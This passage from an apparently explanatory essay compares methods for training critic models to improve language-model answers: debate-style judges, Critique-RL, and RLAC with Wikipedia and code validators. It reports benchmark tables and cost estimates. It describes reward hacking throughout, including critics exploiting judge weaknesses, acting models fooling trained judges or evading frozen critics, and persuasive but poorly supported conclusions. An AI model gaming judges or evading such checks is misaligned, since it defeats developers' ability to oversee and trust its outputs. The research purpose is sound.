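- **Convincing:** the critic wrote to the frozen judge, and earned its reward when the judge reached the correct verdict.

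The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The two rewards measure different tasks, so the heights of their curves aren't directly comparable, but the critic evidently could not easily convey to the judge the information it used to classify solutions.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too unresponsive to critiques. Either would slow learning. If the judge votes the same way whatever the critic writes, all critiques of an answer get the same reward and training has no difference to reinforce. If the judge is evenly split, the average of eight votes varies by about 0.18 by chance alone, while a critique that wins half an extra vote raises the average by only 0.06. Kenton and colleagues did not examine the critiques in detail, so the cause is still unknown.

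In debate training generally, an opposing critic can win votes by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, but a critic rewarded for correct verdicts has to move the judge toward the truth, which sometimes means defending right answers. If that is much harder to learn, changing the reward will remove the incentive to lie but won't quickly produce useful critiques.

A developer could use the classifying critic as the judge, which would leave no separate judge to persuade. But training would then reward the acting model for exploiting that critic's errors. Liu and colleagues found that acting models could fool models trained specifically as judges.

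### A critic that guides revision

*Critique-RL* also rewards a critic for correct classification, but there is no judge for the critic to persuade. An acting model, trained beforehand to follow critiques and then kept fixed, answers a mathematics question. The critic labels the answer right or wrong and gives advice, and the acting model writes a revised answer.

As described earlier, rewards based only on the model's answers made this critic either too timid or too aggressive. During those runs, it got better at recognising right answers or wrong ones, but worse at recognising the other kind. The remedy was to train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the truth and 0 if not. In the second, its reward is

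$$R = r_{\text{revised}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{verdict}}$$

where *r*<sub>revised</sub> is 1 if the revised answer is right, and *r*<sub>verdict</sub> is the first-stage reward. A further penalty keeps the critic close to the model that came out of the first stage.

These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B as both acting model and critic. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of final answers that were correct. The last shows how often the critic's verdict on a MATH answer was correct.

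| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 | |
| Trained only to imitate critiques | 51.84 | 78.77 | 59.45 | 67.59 |
| CTRL | 53.86 | 81.35 | 64.96 | 71.42 |
| *Critique-RL* | 58.40 | 87.72 | 65.75 | 85.20 |

The paper's headline gain of 9.02 points is the average improvement over using no critic. The average gain over CTRL, which rewards the critic only for the revised answer, is 3.9 points. On the AQuA test set of 254 multiple-choice algebra questions, the lead over CTRL is two questions. The paper also reports the best results from each training run, which probably inflates the scores of all the trained critics somewhat.

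The improvement in verdicts is clearer. On GSM8K, a critic that approved every answer would be right 76% of the time. The imitating critic was right 79% of the time, and the one trained in two stages was right 90% of the time.

Most of the benefit seems to come from rewarding correct verdicts and useful advice together. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, training with both stages gave a final accuracy of 48.6%. Skipping the first stage lowered this to 47.6%, and skipping the second lowered it to 45.9%. Keeping both stages but removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second gave 47.3%. Repeating the two stages raised accuracy to 51.0%.

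True labels therefore helped quickly here and slowly at Google DeepMind. The difference may depend on which model receives the critique, since a model trained to follow advice should be easier to influence than a judge that resists changing its verdict. The two experiments also used different models, problems and measures, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Both methods need answers that a developer can check. A developer could train the critic on tasks that have labels and then use it on tasks that don't. The trained critic raised accuracy on two sets of questions it had not trained on, from 80.3% to 89.7% on the simple word problems of SVAMP and from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA, whose questions require university-level theorems. But both sets are mainly mathematical, and neither tests whether the critic would recognise a poor essay or an unsafe plan.

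### Letting an outside check settle the dispute

*RLAC*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaces the judge with the external validator described earlier. In the experiments on biographies, one round works as follows:

1. The acting model writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. For each biography, the critic names a sentence and states, in at most eight words, a claim in it that it believes to be false. It does this four times.
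3. The validator first checks that the sentence really makes that claim.
4. If it does, the validator checks the claim against Wikipedia.
5. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the acting model 0. Otherwise the acting model earns 1 and the critic 0.

Training then uses direct preference optimisation, which takes a preferred and a rejected output for the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The acting model's preferred output is a biography that survived, and the critic's is an accusation that the validator confirmed.

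The third step stops the critic from criticizing statements the solution doesn't contain, as Google DeepMind's critic did. A similar check on quotations would be easy to add to debate training, but it would prevent only this problem.

The researchers used 120 people for training and 50 for testing. They compared the method with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a fixed reward model that gives each biography a single score. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the averages were:

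| Method | True claims | False claims | Factual precision | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | |
| ArmoRM | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | |
| FactTune-FS | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| *RLAC* | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The trained model stated slightly fewer true claims than the one trained with FactTune-FS, so its higher precision comes from making fewer false ones. It needs fewer validator calls because the critic picks out only four of the about 30 separate claims in an eight-sentence biography. The count of calls doesn't include training or running the critic.

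Precision first fell from 0.653 to 0.641 because the untrained critic often flagged true or trivial claims, then rose once the critic had improved. The advantage over checking every claim also held across three runs with Qwen3-4B, where average precision was 0.831 against 0.793, with a standard deviation of about 0.016 for each. On questions about common medical conditions, the 4B model's precision rose from 0.909 to 0.955, with about a seventh of the validator calls that FactTune-FS used to reach 0.945.

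### The same game with code

For code, the critic writes an input meant to make the program fail. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares their outputs. The critic never has to provide the correct output, so a miscalculation like the one in the random-walk example wouldn't matter.

In one training problem, the acting model had to write a function that resizes a drawing and fills any new area with empty pixels. Its program returned a blank canvas of the right size. The critic at first proposed resizing an empty canvas, where the mistake makes no difference. After training, it proposed enlarging a filled-in canvas, which shows that the program erases the picture.

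The code results are less impressive than the biography results. Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, *RLAC* raised the average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the dataset's existing tests and 55.3 for training with a reward model. Starting from the base version of the same model, it raised the score from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for the existing tests and 49.1 for the reward model. The method used 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000, but its lead over the existing tests is less than a point in both cases, and the repeated runs covered only the biographies.

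The validator here also depends on existing tests. A language model wrote the reference solutions, and the researchers kept only those that passed the dataset's own tests. A developer who has such tests could train on them directly, though the critic adds inputs that the tests miss.

### When there is no validator

The researchers replaced the validator's rulings with random ones to test how much training depends on them. With Qwen3-4B, final precision was 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. An adversarial critic therefore adds nothing useful if the rulings carry no information.

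A validator that rules at random is the extreme case of an unreliable one. The validator for code was also imperfect, because language models had written the dataset's tests and some were faulty, but training still helped. Nobody has measured how accurate a validator must be for training to help, or how the acting model behaves when the validator's errors are predictable enough to exploit.

The researchers expect the method to extend to stories and scientific writing. Much of a scientific text consists of claims that can be checked against references, but a critic's objection that a story's ending is implausible cannot be checked this way. A language model would have to judge the objection, which brings back the risk of judge hacking.

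Even then, the design might help by showing the judge only one short claim and the sentence it refers to. Without the critic's rhetoric, the judge has less to sway it than if it read a full argument, but it also loses any explanation that might help it see a subtle flaw.

### Does the critic have to be trained?

A frozen critic would be simpler and use less compute, but the evidence conflicts on whether it is good enough. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that frozen critics did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes worse. They give no figures, but conclude that training the critic along with the acting model is essential. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, however, critiques from an untrained model helped, and selecting the most damaging critiques added little.

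*RLAC* offers the most detailed comparison, with Qwen3-4B writing eight-sentence biographies:

| Critic | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
| Trained | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic gave slightly higher precision because the acting model learned to say less, dropping more than two-thirds of the false claims but also some true ones. With a trained critic, the model stated more true claims than before. The researchers see the frozen critic's precision as inflated, which is fair, but a frozen critic can still be useful with a good validator.

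The frozen critic became easier to evade. By the later rounds, about 81% of its accusations failed the validator's check, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. On code, the share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real fault fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's inputs had become small variations on earlier ones.

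It is less certain whether this harmed the final programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the model trained with a frozen critic solved 92.1% and the one trained with an adapting critic solved 93.3%, a difference of two problems. The score was also 92.1% when the researchers kept the adapting critic but had GPT-4o write the reference solutions.

Several differences could explain why frozen critics helped in some experiments and not in others:

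- **Adaptation.** In training, the acting model can learn what a frozen critic misses. In best-of-N selection, it never updates.
- **Relative skill.** A frozen critic stays at its starting level while the acting model improves, so it may fall behind even if the acting model learns no tricks.
- **Noise.** Arcadia Alignment averaged scores over 50 critiques of each answer. A training run normally uses one.
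- **False accusations.** A validator throws these out, but an LLM judge may believe them.
- **Shared weights.** Practice at criticising may also make a model better at solving problems. A frozen critic can't provide this benefit.

Matched runs could distinguish between most of these explanations. They would all use the same starting model, judge and learning rate, train on the same number of answers at each step, and continue well past the peak in judge-only accuracy.

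| Critic | What the run would test |
|---|---|
| None | How far and how fast accuracy falls without a critic |
| Frozen starting model | Whether a fixed critic helps at first and then fails |
| Regularly updated copy of the acting model, never trained on critiques | Whether the critic only needs to keep up in general skill |
| Separate model trained to criticise | Whether learning to criticise adds anything further |
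| Same weights as the acting model, trained in both roles | Whether practice at criticising improves the answers |

If the frozen critic failed but the updated copy did as well as the trained critics, developers could avoid training a critic to persuade the judge, which would remove much of the critic's incentive to hack. A second run with the frozen critic, with the score averaged over several critiques of each answer, would test the effect of noise.

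In Google DeepMind's run, the critic improved consistently only for about the first quarter of training. A developer could instead freeze the critic at that point and use the rest of the training for answers. The acting model might then learn to evade the frozen critic, as happened in *RLAC*, so the developer would still need to watch for a late fall in accuracy.

### What a critic costs

Training with a judge alone takes eight verdicts per answer. When a critic is added, about half of each batch trains critiquing, so a developer needs about twice as many samples to train on the same number of answers. That means about 16 verdicts and two critiques for each answer trained. With a rebuttal, only a third of the samples train the original answers, which raises the number of verdicts to about 24. The judge also has to read more text for each verdict.

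The lower learning rate adds to this. If a quarter of the rate means four times as many steps, as roughly assumed before, a run with one critique would need about eight times as many verdicts to make the same progress. Kenton and colleagues don't give a total cost.

Developers also have to choose between shared weights, which may interfere with each other's training, and separate weights, which double the memory needed. Kenton and colleagues list two more drawbacks: the software is more complicated, and training is generally harder to get right. They had to adjust the game repeatedly to balance it, and they expect the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

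These costs end with training, because users receive only the acting model's first answer. A critic that guides revision keeps costing money after training, since every question needs an answer, a critique and a revised answer. *Critique-RL* found that on MATH, this process still beat using the same number of calls to generate three separate answers and take a majority vote.

True labels and validators require someone to write reference answers or tests, or to maintain a source that a program can consult. Where these already exist, the developer has to compare using a critic with simply rewarding correct answers.

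### Tasks with no answer key

The case for using a critic is strongest on tasks where no such check exists, but the remedies have the least evidence there. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to these tasks the most critical open question. Their examples include summaries of long documents or of a coding agent's work, open-ended research, and decisions that trade one value against another. They present their own runs on mathematics as an early step.

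The biographies and medical answers in *RLAC* are free-form text, but the reward covers only facts a program can look up. *Critique-RL* includes an experiment on news summaries, where no simple rule can check the output, but its critic guides revisions and does not inform a judge's reward. OpenAI came closer to production use by having CriticGPT help human reviewers check ChatGPT's training data, but did not train a new model on the improved labels.

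A developer could combine the methods, using a validator for the factual claims in an answer and a judge with a critic for everything else. In a research summary, for example, a program could check claims about what each study found against the studies themselves, but it could not check a judgement about which evidence matters most. The combined reward would therefore be harder to hack on the factual claims than on the judgement. Training might then produce summaries with accurate details and a persuasive but poorly supported conclusion, and a reader who checked only the details would miss the problem.
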